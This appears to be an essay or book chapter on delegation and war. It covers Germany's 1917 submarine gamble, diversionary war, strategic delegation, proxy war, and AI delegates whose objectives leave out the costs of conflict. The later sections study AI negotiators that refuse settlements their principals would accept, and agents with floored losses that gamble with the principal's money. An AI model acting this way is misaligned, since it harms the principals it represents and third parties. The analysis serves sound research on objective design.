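The reply is convincing for a single decision. Over a whole war, though, a leader may behave like Fearon's gambler, because one who loses a gamble and remains in office is still below the threshold, probably further below it, and has a reason to gamble again. Goemans and Fey themselves suggest that Germany made a series of growing gambles in the First World War. It tried to foment revolution in Russia from 1915, attacked at Verdun in 1916, launched its submarine campaign in 1917, and in 1918 ordered the stormtrooper offensives and an attempted sortie by the fleet. Leaders with no taste for risk could have made these choices, although from outside the pattern looks much like compulsion.

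### Germany's submarine decision

On 9 January 1917, Germany's leaders decided to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines would attack merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. The campaign began on 1 February, and on 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany. Goemans and Fey use Germany's decision to illustrate their mechanism.

By the end of 1916, Germany's political and military leaders had become deeply pessimistic. General Ludendorff later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war lasted. The leaders also feared what a modest peace might bring at home. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in the Reichstag before the war, with 110 seats, and the landowners, industrialists and officials who ran the country refused to share power with them. Instead, they hoped to reward the population with the spoils of victory.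 They planned to settle Germans on annexed land and wanted enemy payments to cover the war debts so that taxes would not have to rise. Many of them warned that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy.

Britain's leaders had another way to reward their people, which was to extend the vote. The reform they prepared during the war became the act of 1918, which more than doubled the electorate. They also expected to win. In the model's terms, the German leaders needed a larger share than the British leaders did to survive, but expected to get a smaller one.

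On 18 December 1916, Wilson asked all the warring countries to state their terms. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, replied the next day by demanding complete restitution, full reparation and guarantees, including the removal of the Prussian military caste. Germany's rulers would have had to give up the power they were fighting to keep if they had accepted.

Germany's leaders knew that the submarine campaign might bring the United States into the war. Their ambassador in Washington had repeatedly warned that it would. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with the country's future. The day before the decision, Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up a meeting with Ludendorff and the head of the naval staff with the words "We count upon war with America". When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals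 were mistaken, the Admiralty asked what he expected by autumn if Germany left its submarines unused and had to beg for peace. The foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, said he would be the first to reject the campaign if anyone could show him a way to a reasonable peace.

Goemans and Fey consider two rival explanations and argue against both. One is that Germany wanted to signal its resolve. But it had already started submarine campaigns in February 1915 and March 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third. The other is that German leaders held out for better terms because they didn't trust their enemies to keep a treaty. But Bethmann Hollweg was willing to restore Belgium, with conditions, in exchange for the return of Germany's colonies, which could provide jobs and raw materials but would have been far less useful than Belgium in a future war.

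The documents leave little doubt that German leaders knew they were gambling, and that many of them connected victory with the survival of their regime. It is less clear that the gamble was bad for Germany by their own estimates. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign widened the range of possible outcomes without improving the average, and Karl Helfferich, the interior secretary, predicted in August 1916 that the submarines would bring nothing but catastrophe. But Ludendorff thought the alternative was defeat, and a government that cared only about the country might also accept poor odds to avoid defeat. Ruling this out would require knowing how German leaders compared a moderate defeat with a total one. Bethmann Hollweg asked the Admiralty for that comparison, but it avoided making one.

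It is also uncertain whether Germany turned down a settlement that would have been better for the country. Lloyd George's terms were harsh for Germany as well as its rulers, and nobody had offered the equivalent of the 40 in the first example. Goemans and Fey argue that Britain would rather let Germany gamble than make concessions for peace. They show that British leaders worried about the submarines. But the cabinet warning they cite came on 28 December, nine days after Lloyd George's speech, and said that an unrestricted campaign would probably begin the next year. They quote no British leader who weighed a more generous offer against that danger.

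Some of the testimony also comes from memoirs that Ludendorff and Bethmann Hollweg published after the defeat, when both had reputations to protect. Bethmann Hollweg's position further complicates the case, because agreeing to the submarine campaign may have been the safe choice for him. The generals and the Kaiser threatened his post because he opposed the gamble, before anyone knew its result. Hans Peter Hanssen, a member of the Reichstag, wrote in his diary on 20 December that the chancellor's days were numbered unless he gave in over the submarines.

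In the deliberations that Goemans and Fey quote, the participants treat attacks on neutral shipping as a danger because they might bring in America. Nobody weighs the deaths of neutral sailors and passengers, who were third parties to the conflict. Goemans and Fey chose the case because it was important. They say that it shows the mechanism operating once, and acknowledge that it cannot replace a test on many wars.

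### Do insecure leaders start more wars?

The broader tests mostly concern diversionary war, in which a leader starts a conflict abroad to gain support at home. If leaders facing removal are drawn to gambles, one might expect insecure leaders to start more conflicts than secure ones.

In *The Political Economy of Warfare* (2006), the economist Edward Glaeser models how starting a war can help an incumbent stay in power even without victory. Citizens in the model know how good the incumbent is at fighting a war but not how good a challenger would be, so changing leaders becomes risky once a war begins. An incumbent who is a capable war leader but otherwise unpopular may therefore start one. A popular incumbent would keep office anyway and has no reason to take on the burdens of leading a country at war.

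Glaeser's historical cases support this mainly for monarchs and dictators. Napoleon III and Bismarck used wars to strengthen their regimes, and in 1914 the rulers of Austria-Hungary and Russia faced severe unrest at home. But Glaeser finds no solid evidence that American incumbents between 1896 and 1975 became more warlike to improve their electoral chances. The pressure more often came from their opponents, as when nationalists pushed President McKinley towards war with Spain in 1898. Challengers with little hope of office can gain by calling for a war they will probably never have to lead. Glaeser suggests that dictators fight more because they have more to gain from staying in power and more control over what the public hears. But these case histories are brief and do not count the insecure rulers who kept the peace.

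However, in *Peace through Insecurity*, a statistical study of the same question, Goemans and another political scientist, Giacomo Chiozza, argue that leaders with an insecure hold on office are less likely to start international conflicts. This is a serious problem for the simple theory of diversionary war, but less of one for the S-shaped curve, on which a leader gambles only if success would secure office. A president who is unpopular because of a recession may gain nothing from winning a border dispute, and could lose any remaining support by losing it.

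Studies of diversionary war disagree partly because they are hard to design. A leader's fear of removal may affect the decision to fight, but the fighting also affects the risk of removal, and very few studies estimate both effects together (Chiozza and Goemans 2004). Most also use a country in a given year as the unit of study, though the theory is about individual leaders. If one president falls in June and the successor starts a war in September, a study of this kind can link the first leader's insecurity to the second leader's war. Foreign governments may also avoid quarrels with a leader who looks desperate, and the wars this prevents never enter the data.

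The premise that a war's outcome can change a leader's prospects has firmer support. *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2004) examined how domestic and international factors affect how long leaders stay in office, and Goemans and Fey cite it as evidence for this premise. That gives leaders a personal reason to care about the outcome, but it doesn't show that those near removal choose riskier courses.

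Term limits largely remove the threat of being voted out for leaders in their final term. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, studied militarised disputes involving 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000. Leaders in their final term were more likely to initiate conflict than leaders who could run again. We would expect the reverse if democratic leaders started conflicts mainly to stay in office.

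The finding fits the broader theory of unpaid costs, because voters can no longer punish a final-term leader at the next election. It also fits the upper half of the S-shaped curve, where the threat of removal makes a leader cautious. The same threat could restrain a leader who expects to win re-election but make one who expects to lose more willing to gamble. The comparison is a limited test of either idea, because final-term leaders have also been in office longer and a militarised dispute can end well short of war. The finding may therefore reflect experience or a greater readiness to make threats.

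A leader's choice also depends on what happens after losing office. In the first example, the delegate treats every outcome below 50 as equally bad. Suppose instead that keeping office is worth 1 to a leader, a quiet retirement after accepting 40 is worth 0, and prison after a heavy defeat is worth −1. Fighting is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the leader settles. If accepting 40 would also lead to prison, settling is worth −1 and the leader fights. Goemans and Fey leave these differences out of their model, but they propose adding them and suggest that democratic leaders usually have better prospects after office than authoritarian ones.

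Chiozza and Goemans's *Leaders and International Conflict* uses a competing-risks model, which estimates how long leaders stay in office, with a separate risk for each way of leaving. The model can therefore distinguish a prime minister likely to lose the next election from a dictator likely to fall in a coup. The two may be equally insecure, but perhaps only the dictator has nothing left to lose by fighting.

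## Why might a principal want a delegate that fights too readily?

A leader who gambles to stay in office harms the people he represents, and they would stop him if they could. But people also choose aggressive delegates on purpose, because an opponent may concede more to a negotiator who seems ready to fight. Economists use the term strategic delegation for choosing a delegate whose aims differ from one's own in order to bargain better.

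A principal can gain from a delegate that fights too readily, as the lawsuit between the supplier and the buyer shows. A trial is worth 50,000 dollars to the supplier after legal costs, so a buyer who makes one final offer needs to offer only 50,000. Suppose the supplier openly hands the case to an AI system that ignores legal costs and will refuse anything below 60,000. A trial would cost the buyer 70,000 on average, including its own legal costs, so the buyer is better off offering 60,000. The supplier gains 10,000 by choosing a delegate that ignores the supplier's 10,000 in legal costs, and the case settles without a trial.

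The same system's refusal of 55,000 in the original case was slack if the managers had never considered how it treated legal fees. If they chose the system for its stubbornness and the buyer failed to notice, the refusal was a risk they accepted, even though the software could be identical in both cases.

### Schelling's bargaining agent

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. His example is a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants to pay 16,000. If he just refuses to go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. Paying more would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, and a seller who prefers 16,000 to no sale has to accept.

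A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. A board of directors can authorise its representative to pay at most 16,000, then make sure that the board cannot meet again for several months. A delegate may also have its own reasons to hold firm. A motorist's threat to sue over a minor accident is not very convincing, but an insurance company's is, because the company will deal with more accidents and has to protect its reputation.

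Schelling also saw that the tactic could fail if the seller offers the person who took the bet a small sum to release the buyer. That person will get nothing if the house sells for 16,000, so even a small sum is attractive. The commitment therefore holds only while the other side cannot reach whoever can undo it. In the lawsuit, the buyer's lawyer could get around the supplier's AI system by phoning a manager.

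The more serious danger is that both sides commit at the same time. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by mail, where an offer binds its writer once signed. If the buyer signs at 16,000 and the seller signs at 19,000 before either letter arrives, there is no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at almost any price in between.

### When both sides choose aggressive delegates

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when competing firms all use this tactic. Each of two owners hires a manager and decides how far to reward profit and how far to reward sales. The managers learn each other's incentives and then decide how much to produce. A manager whose reward is a fraction α of profit plus 1 − α of sales is in effect maximising

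sales − α × costs

so α is the manager's cost weight. An owner who sets it below 1 makes the manager undercount the firm's costs by design.

Suppose the market price is 50 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. If both managers count costs in full, each firm produces 10 units and earns 100. If only one owner can choose what fraction of costs a manager counts, the best choice is 0.625. That manager produces 15 units, the rival cuts back to 7.5, and the firms earn 112.5 and 56.25. But if both owners can choose, they both settle on 0.7. Each firm then makes 12 units, the price falls from 30 to 26, and each earns 72 instead of 100.

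Neither owner can escape this by going back to a manager who counts every cost, because the rival's manager would take advantage. The owners lose money through their own choices, and both managers are only following their contracts. Customers get more goods at a lower price, though, so the result isn't wasteful. In war, nobody gains from the part of the losses that comes from destruction.

The tactic also depends on the rival backing down. When firms sell different products and compete on price, an aggressive manager who cuts prices leads the rival to cut prices too. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then prefer milder managers, with cost weights above 1, and both firms earn more.

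*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) applies the same idea to bargaining. Two parties each choose a negotiator, and unless the parties have identical tastes, both choose someone whose preferences differ from their own. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both end up worse off than if they had represented themselves. Jackson and Morelli point out that the choice of negotiators in Jones's model affects neither what happens if talks fail nor which agreements are possible. In their own model it affects both, so a country can choose a leader so aggressive that no agreement is possible.

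### Choosing a biased leader

Jackson and Morelli return to their two countries, each with wealth of 100, where war costs each side 10 on average. They ask whether the citizens would choose an unbiased leader or one with a bias of 3. The citizens themselves are unbiased and care only about what their country can expect to gain or lose. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B chooses bias 1 | B chooses bias 3 |
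|---|---|---|
| **A chooses bias 1** | Peace, no payment: 0, 0 | A pays B: −10, +10 |
| **A chooses bias 3** | B pays A: +10, −10 | War: −10, −10 |

If B has an unbiased leader, A's citizens want a biased one, who will bring in a payment of 10. If B has a biased leader, choosing a biased leader for A would make war certain, because both leaders would expect to gain from it and neither would pay to avoid it. Game theorists call this pattern Hawk-Dove, where each side wants to be aggressive only if the other gives way. Jackson and Morelli conclude that one country will choose a biased leader and the other will not.

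If the leader's bias is exactly 3, giving up 10 is as bad for the unbiased side as fighting a war and losing 10 on average. With a slightly lower bias of 2.5, the leader can extract only 8, so the unbiased side is better off giving that up than fighting.

If countries can choose any bias, other peaceful outcomes are possible. By Jackson and Morelli's formula, both could choose a bias of 1.5. Neither leader would then want to attack, neither would pay anything for peace, and a higher bias on either side would cause a war. In another outcome, B's leader has a bias of 1.2, A's leader has a bias of about 2.1, and B pays 6 for peace. A moderately biased leader can therefore protect a country from larger demands.

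The game doesn't determine which country will be the aggressive one. If A chooses first and B can see the choice, A takes that role and collects the payment. If they choose at the same time, each may pick an aggressive leader in the hope that the other won't. Jackson and Morelli consider only countries that make a definite choice. If countries can instead randomise between a bias of 1 and a bias of 2.5, there is an equilibrium in which each picks the aggressive leader 80 per cent of the time, and war follows 64 per cent of the time. The citizens on both sides wanted a peaceful outcome, so these wars result from miscoordination between the principals, even though the leaders they chose fight willingly.

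In other outcomes, both countries choose extremely biased leaders and are certain to fight. Each does so only because it expects the other's leader to be so extreme that buying peace would cost more than war. Jackson and Morelli consider these outcomes less reasonable, since a country might face a milder opponent and would then regret having ruled out a deal.

### When the spoils are uncertain

In the peaceful outcomes, the aggressive leader never has to fight. That changes if citizens must choose a leader before they know how much a war would be worth. In Jackson and Morelli's extended example, the winner of a war takes either 40 or 60 per cent of the loser's wealth. A chooses its leader first, B responds with an unbiased one, and then both learn the size of the spoils. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the spoils will be the smaller 40 per cent.

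| Bias of A's leader | If the spoils are 40% | If the spoils are 60% | Average result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B pays 5 | B pays 10 | +5.5 |
| 3 | B pays 10 | War, A loses 10 on average | +8 |

With the larger spoils, a leader with a bias of 3 would demand almost 17 to stay at peace, but B will pay at most 10. A's citizens choose this leader anyway, because the extra 5 they usually collect outweighs a one-in-ten chance of war. They would switch to the safer leader if the chance of the smaller spoils fell below 80 per cent.

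I would call the resulting war a consequence of design rather than slack. When the larger spoils turn up, the leader acts against the wishes of A's citizens, who would much rather accept 10 than fight. But they chose the leader for the sake of the payments, knowing this might happen. B's citizens, who had no say in the choice, lose 10 on average whether they pay or fight.

Jackson and Morelli conclude that if countries could not make payments for peace, citizens would always want an unbiased leader, because an aggressive one could not extract any payments. Enforceable treaties and payments prevent many wars, but they also give citizens a reason to choose leaders who occasionally start wars.

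### The delegate must be visible and hard to replace

When the larger spoils turn up, A's citizens would gain 20 by instantly replacing their leader with a milder one, if they could. But B would know this too, so it would stop paying 10 to the aggressive leader in ordinary times and wait for the citizens to back down. An aggressive delegate is useful only if the principal cannot easily replace it.

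The other side must also be able to see how the delegate has been instructed. Suppose the supplier secretly instructs its AI system to ignore legal costs. The buyer's offer cannot depend on an instruction it does not know about, so the system will receive the same offers as any other and turn down some that the supplier would have accepted. If the buyer guesses that the system is stubborn and offers 60,000, a system that counts every cost would accept that too. For any given offer, secret stubbornness therefore gains the supplier nothing and may lead to a trial.

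Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized this objection. Hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments when principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that an ordinary contract could solve the problems between them. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing the first move removes the advantage of moving first. The intuition is that an opponent who already expects a certain delegate will dismiss a faint sign of a different one as a mistake.

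These results rest on strict assumptions, and Katz found that hidden contracts can matter when his assumptions do not hold. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) note that delegation is not obviously useless when the other side cannot observe it. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which hidden delegation still helps, depending on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the situation may repeat, and how likely the opponent is to observe the arrangement. Fershtman and Judd also rely on repetition. They assume that firms rarely change their managers' contracts, so managers who compete for long enough will learn each other's true incentives.

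Visible contracts can also help keep the peace. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when both sides know each other's contracts, principals can use them to make cooperation the only equilibrium.

### Proxy war

States that arm foreign rebels have a different reason to delegate. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, argued that they do it to avoid some of the costs of fighting an enemy directly, though they give up some control over their foreign policy. A state that sends its own army loses soldiers and equipment, but if it sends money and weapons instead, most of the people who die are rebels and local civilians.

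In the dispute over 100, suppose A can fight through rebels with the same chance of winning and lose 2 instead of 10. A leader who counts all of A's losses will then refuse any offer below 58, rather than any below 50. A has shifted the other losses to people who have no say in its decision, like the supplier that passes its legal costs on to subcontractors.

Governments often support rebel groups in other countries. Of the 285 rebel groups active since 1945 in Salehyan's data, 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign government, and another 30 were alleged to have one. In about 15 per cent of country-years between 1946 and 2003, a state faced a rebellion with foreign backing. In most cases the sponsor provided weapons or money, but in twenty it also sent troops to fight alongside the rebels.

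Studies of war that count only clashes between national armies miss most of this. The standard data that Salehyan examined recorded no militarised dispute between Iran and Israel, despite Iran's support for Hezbollah and Hamas. They recorded one minor fishing dispute between Nicaragua and El Salvador, although Nicaragua armed Salvadoran rebels for much of the 1980s.

The data on how often states support rebels can't establish their motives. Some sponsors may have joined a local war out of sympathy. Salehyan distinguishes this from delegation because the sponsor then has little control over the war's aims. He calls his evidence preliminary and does not test whether sponsors chose rebels to save costs.

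The sponsor of a proxy war intends to avoid the costs of fighting. Slack arises from what the rebels do with the sponsor's support. Salehyan distinguishes two problems. A sponsor may pick an incompetent or unreliable group because it knows too little beforehand, and the group may later act against the sponsor's wishes. For example, there is slack if the rebels march on the capital when the sponsor wants them to keep up pressure on a border province. The harm they do to civilians along the way may or may not be part of the plan, and the sponsor has little reason to care which.

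Proxy forces also make awkward bargaining delegates. Salehyan suggests that Iran and Syria back Hezbollah partly to increase their leverage, but a sponsor gains leverage only if its opponent knows who is behind the attacks. A sponsor that hides its role to avoid retaliation gives up some of that leverage. Sponsors must also be able to stop the fighting once they receive a concession, because an opponent has no reason to concede anything if the rebels will fight on regardless.

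### Can an AI system be a credible tough negotiator?

A firm can change an AI system's prompt within seconds, usually without the other side knowing. If the firm announces that the system will never settle for less than 60,000, the buyer has little reason to believe it, because the firm can quietly tell the system to accept 50,000 on the last day. Showing the buyer a copy of the prompt helps little, since the buyer cannot tell whether the firm is using it.

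Model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, take much longer to change. If a firm uses a well-known model, its opponents can also test that model before the negotiation, and there is some evidence that they could learn something useful. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, with language models as buyer and seller. When both sides used copies of the same model and the same kind of prompt, buyers captured an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

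But those tendencies are a weak basis for a commitment. They shift when the opponent runs a different model, and a firm can change suppliers far more easily than a country can change its leader. Knowing the model also doesn't reveal the prompt. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and colleagues in which different people instructed the same model and the results varied substantially from person to person.

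A public record is more promising. A firm whose system settles thousands of disputes is in the position of Schelling's insurance company, because one generous settlement could encourage every later opponent to hold out. But as Schelling noted, such a reputation requires outsiders to see both the first offer and the final outcome. If the settlements are confidential, opponents know the firm can concede without damaging its reputation.

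Liang and Xu also tested directly whether a principal gains by giving its delegate false information about how much the principal loses from delay. In their game, a principal with a patience of 0.7 loses 30 per cent of a deal's value for every extra round, and one with 0.9 loses 10 per cent. If a principal's true figure is 0.7 but it gives its delegate 0.9, the delegate counts only a third of the first round's loss, so it can hold out for longer.

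With a true patience of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for the seller, on average, when the prompt overstated the seller's patience as 0.9. For the buyer, overstatement was best with three models, the true figure with four and understatement with two. When the true figure was 0.9, all nine models earned the most for the seller when the prompt gave that figure, but Liang and Xu tested no higher figure. Five of the nine earned more for the buyer when the prompt gave a lower figure.

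So a delegate that undercounts its principal's costs can benefit the principal with current language models, though far from always. The experiment also favoured the tactic, because the prompts told both delegates how patient each side was supposed to be. With a private prompt, the opponent would not see this. Liang and Xu also kept the opponent's patience fixed at 0.9 while varying the other side's, so they did not test what happens when both principals choose. In Fershtman and Judd's market, letting both firms choose turned a gain for one into a loss for both.

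Stubbornness mostly caused delay in these negotiations, since the models reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of the main experiments. It would do more harm in a lawsuit or a war. Where prompts are private and easy to change, a principal has little strategic reason to take that risk, so a refusal that hurts the principal is more likely to be slack or error than a tactic.

Some firms may be using such delegates unintentionally. According to Liang and Xu, commercial negotiating systems such as Pactum and Arkestro work from contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules, with no figure for the cost of delay. When Liang and Xu removed that cost from their own prompts, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

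## How can an AI delegate come to leave out the costs of conflict?

An AI delegate gets its objective from the people who train and instruct it, so it can ignore a cost of conflict simply because they left it out. This can happen without the self-interest that usually leads human delegates to neglect their principal's losses. A lawyer may take a case to trial for the fees, and a president may fight on to stay in office, but an AI system has no salary, office or life to protect.

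An AI delegate can leave out the costs of conflict without being selfish. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which applies the economics of delegation to AI systems, lists several possible causes: a badly specified goal, missing context, out-of-date memory, conflicting policies, or a mistake in translating the principal's mandate. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that monitoring is costly and that nobody can observe everything that went into a language model's choice, so the principal may not notice the omission.

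### Costs outside the objective

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) measures how far an AI delegate's objective, U, departs from its principal's welfare, W:

D = U − W

In the lawsuit between the supplier and the buyer, a trial was worth 60,000 dollars to the supplier's system and 50,000 to the supplier, so D was 10,000. D was zero for any settlement, because a settlement involved no legal costs for the system to leave out.

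*Post-AGI Economies* examines when markets are efficient in an economy with AI delegates. It assumes, among other things, that each principal's accounts include whatever its delegate uses or wastes. The supplier meets that condition, since it pays its own lawyers. Its system sues anyway because the system's objective leaves out the legal bill, even though the firm's accounts include it.

An objective that lists every cost can still miss those that arrive after the system is scored. Suppose the supplier corrects the omission and scores its system on the award minus legal costs, on the day the court rules. The buyer then takes its business elsewhere, which costs the supplier another 15,000 over the next two years. A trial is now worth 35,000 to the supplier, but the system still scores it at 50,000, so it will refuse an offer of 45,000 that the supplier should accept. The same problem can arise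 when developers train a model by trial and error, because each attempt has to end at some point and damage that appears afterwards can't affect the reward.

### When losses stop at a floor

A delegate can ignore losses even when its written objective counts them in full. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that start with a budget and choose an action in each round. Every gain or loss changes the budget, and an agent must stop when its budget reaches zero. The agents only maximise their total reward, and their objective places no separate value on risk or survival.

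An agent can't lose more than it has. If its budget is b, it experiences an outcome worth R as

max(−b, R)

An AI delegate has limited liability when its own losses are capped and its principal may have to pay the rest. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages a company's investments. If the company goes bankrupt, the system stops collecting rewards, but people may still be liable for the debts.

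An action's value to the agent is the average of these truncated rewards plus the value of the rounds the agent can expect to play afterwards. Truncation encourages gambling because it removes the worst losses, but an agent that runs out of money can't play future rounds, which encourages caution.

Their simplest example is a game with two coins. One always pays 1 dollar. The other pays 10 dollars or costs 10 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. A principal who has to cover every loss should always choose the sure dollar. But an agent with 1 dollar and one round left does better on average with the risky coin. The sure coin leaves it with 2 dollars, while the risky one leaves it with either 11 or nothing, an average of 5.50. The agent counts the whole gain of 10 dollars but only 1 dollar of the loss, and the other 9 fall on the principal.

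With three rounds to play, an agent that takes the sure dollar first and then plays as well as possible ends up with $6.50 on average. If it bets first, it ends up with about $6.88, so it bets. With ten rounds, it can reach $11 by taking the sure dollar every time. Betting first would leave it with only $10 on average, because half the time it would miss the other nine rounds. The agent therefore plays safe in the longer game, even though it still has limited liability.

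Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget chooses whatever is best on average, since no loss can exceed what it has. With a small budget and many rounds ahead, it tends to choose whatever is most likely to keep it in the game. With a small budget and little time left, it chooses the action with the best upside, however bad the downside. In the last round of the coin game, their theorem guarantees that the agent will bet with any budget up to 4 dollars, but direct calculation shows that betting is better with any budget below 8 dollars.

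Another of their examples is an AI assistant whose user will end the conversation if satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The table compares the three options when the user's satisfaction is 10.

| Reply | Possible effects on satisfaction | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
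| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one reply left, the assistant gives the extreme answer. A loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20, because either one ends the conversation.

A floor on the delegate's losses is more dangerous in a dispute than simply leaving out the costs of conflict. Suppose A and B each hold 50 of a disputed 100. War would give each an even chance of taking everything and would cost each of them 10. Each side would end up with 40 on average, so both principals prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60. A's delegate has a budget of 10 and no further rounds to play. If it wins, its score rises by 40. If it is defeated, A loses 60 but the delegate loses only its 10. War is worth 15 to the delegate on average, so it will refuse any settlement that gives A less than 65. B will concede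 no more than 60, so they fight.

A delegate that ignored only the 10 spent on fighting would have accepted anything above 50. Because of the floor, the delegate also ignores most of what A would lose in defeat, and this closes the bargaining range, as it does with a strongly biased leader. The delegate would find war just as attractive if defeat cost A 600.

### Why larger penalties don't work

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that punishing the bad outcome more heavily has no effect once the loss already exceeds the budget, because the agent can't lose any more. Rewarding a safe outcome that the dangerous action never produces can work. For example, the principal could pay the assistant extra whenever the user's reaction is neutral, since only asking for more detail leads to that reaction. Extra pay for a satisfied user would also encourage the extreme answer, which is the most likely to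 satisfy. If every safe action shares some of its possible outcomes with the dangerous one, Jarne Ornia and colleagues can't guarantee that any change to the rewards will prevent the harm.

In the dispute over 100, a bonus for reaching a settlement meets this condition. A's delegate would accept 59 with a bonus of 6, but with a bonus of 40 it would accept 25, which is worse for A than war. A principal therefore needs some idea of how much of the cost of war the delegate is ignoring to choose the bonus well.

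The other remedy is to make the agent care about a longer period. The extra length needed is roughly proportional to the value the agent expects from continuing to play, divided by how much the safer action improves its chance of survival. This can be a lot. In the assistant example, the risky answer was still the best choice at some low budgets with 100 rounds to play, and it stopped being the best choice at any budget only somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A longer horizon also makes the best plan harder to compute, so a developer may have to settle for a shorter horizon.

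All of this assumes an agent that knows the exact probabilities and calculates perfectly. As a small check, Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on the coin game. In the three-round version, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the bet when allowed to compute for as long as they needed, but the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. Every model chose the sure dollar in the ten-round game. These results fit the theory, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. The prompt also didn't specify who would pay the 9 dollars that a losing player did not have. Gemini limited the loss to the player's last dollar in its three-round calculation but counted the full 10 dollars in its ten-round calculation. Its two answers may differ because it treated the loss differently, rather than because the second game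 was longer.

### Programs that play only to win

A pass mark has a similar effect to a floor, because every result below it is equally bad. One example is the delegate that keeps its post only if its principal gets at least 50. Many programs for Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory, have the same kind of objective, because they score a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty.

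Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won its first three games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and lost the fourth. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explained in TechCentral.ie's *AlphaGo's unusual moves prove its AI prowess, say experts* that the program aimed to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin. 9to5Google reported that Hassabis wrote during the fourth game that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but did not detect it until around move 87.

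AlphaGo's play then became strange. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who writes about Go software, singled out moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or future opportunities. He and Mile Gu of Nanyang Technological University, quoted by 9to5Google, both linked the decline to AlphaGo's objective. Hassabis's messages identify where the game went wrong but don't explain why the later moves were so poor.

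A player who is behind has good reason to gamble if only winning counts. *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games* (2018) gives the example that a 5 per cent chance of having more territory than the opponent is better than the certainty of having slightly less. Go players call a risky attack by the player who is behind *shobute*. AlphaGo's threats were worse than a sensible gamble, because a threat that the opponent can easily answer hardly improves the chance of winning. But the points lost through these threats did not count against the program. When almost every move loses, an objective that counts only wins gives a program little reason to prefer a good long shot to a pointless move.

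The same objective makes programs play worse when they are ahead. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that Go programs of this type choose inferior moves in winning positions and often win by only a small margin. A delegate with a pass mark could similarly waste its principal's money once it was sure to win.

Rewarding the margin itself creates a different problem. SAI's developers warn that a small chance of an enormous win could then outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. KataGo, the program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gets a reward for winning and a smaller reward for its score. The score reward levels off as the margin grows. The program therefore has a reason to save points even in a lost game, but little reason to chase an unlikely, enormous win.

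That works well for a board game, where nobody suffers more from losing by 80 points than by 60. Copying the curve for a delegate in a costly dispute would be risky, because it also levels off for large losses and so doesn't make the program avoid an unlikely but very large one. A negotiating system with this reward would take moderate legal bills into account but treat a ruinous verdict as little worse than a bad one, much as if its losses had a floor.

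### What obedience to the principal guarantees

A delegate can also leave out a cost because its principal doesn't pay it, like the faithful system whose supplier passes its legal costs on to subcontractors. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) predicts that AI agents even moderately aligned with their owners will reproduce the mix of cooperation and competition found in human societies. It adds that delegation may make conflicts arise faster and on a larger scale.

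Sourbut and colleagues provide a way to work out what alignment with a principal can achieve. Their delegation game puts the delegates' payoffs beside those of the principals. The original lawsuit, in which the supplier paid its own costs, looks like this in thousands of dollars:

| Outcome | Supplier's system | Buyer's system | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at 55 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
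| Go to trial | 60 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

The supplier has a control problem, because its system's goals differ from the firm's. The trial also involves a failure of cooperation, because the two systems' own payoffs add up to 100 if they settle and only 90 if they go to trial.

Sourbut and colleagues measure delegates' aims separately from their skill, both individually and as a group. Perfect individual alignment means that a delegate ranks all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, exactly as its principal does. This alignment would correct the supplier's system, and it rules out pass marks and floors that the principal doesn't share.

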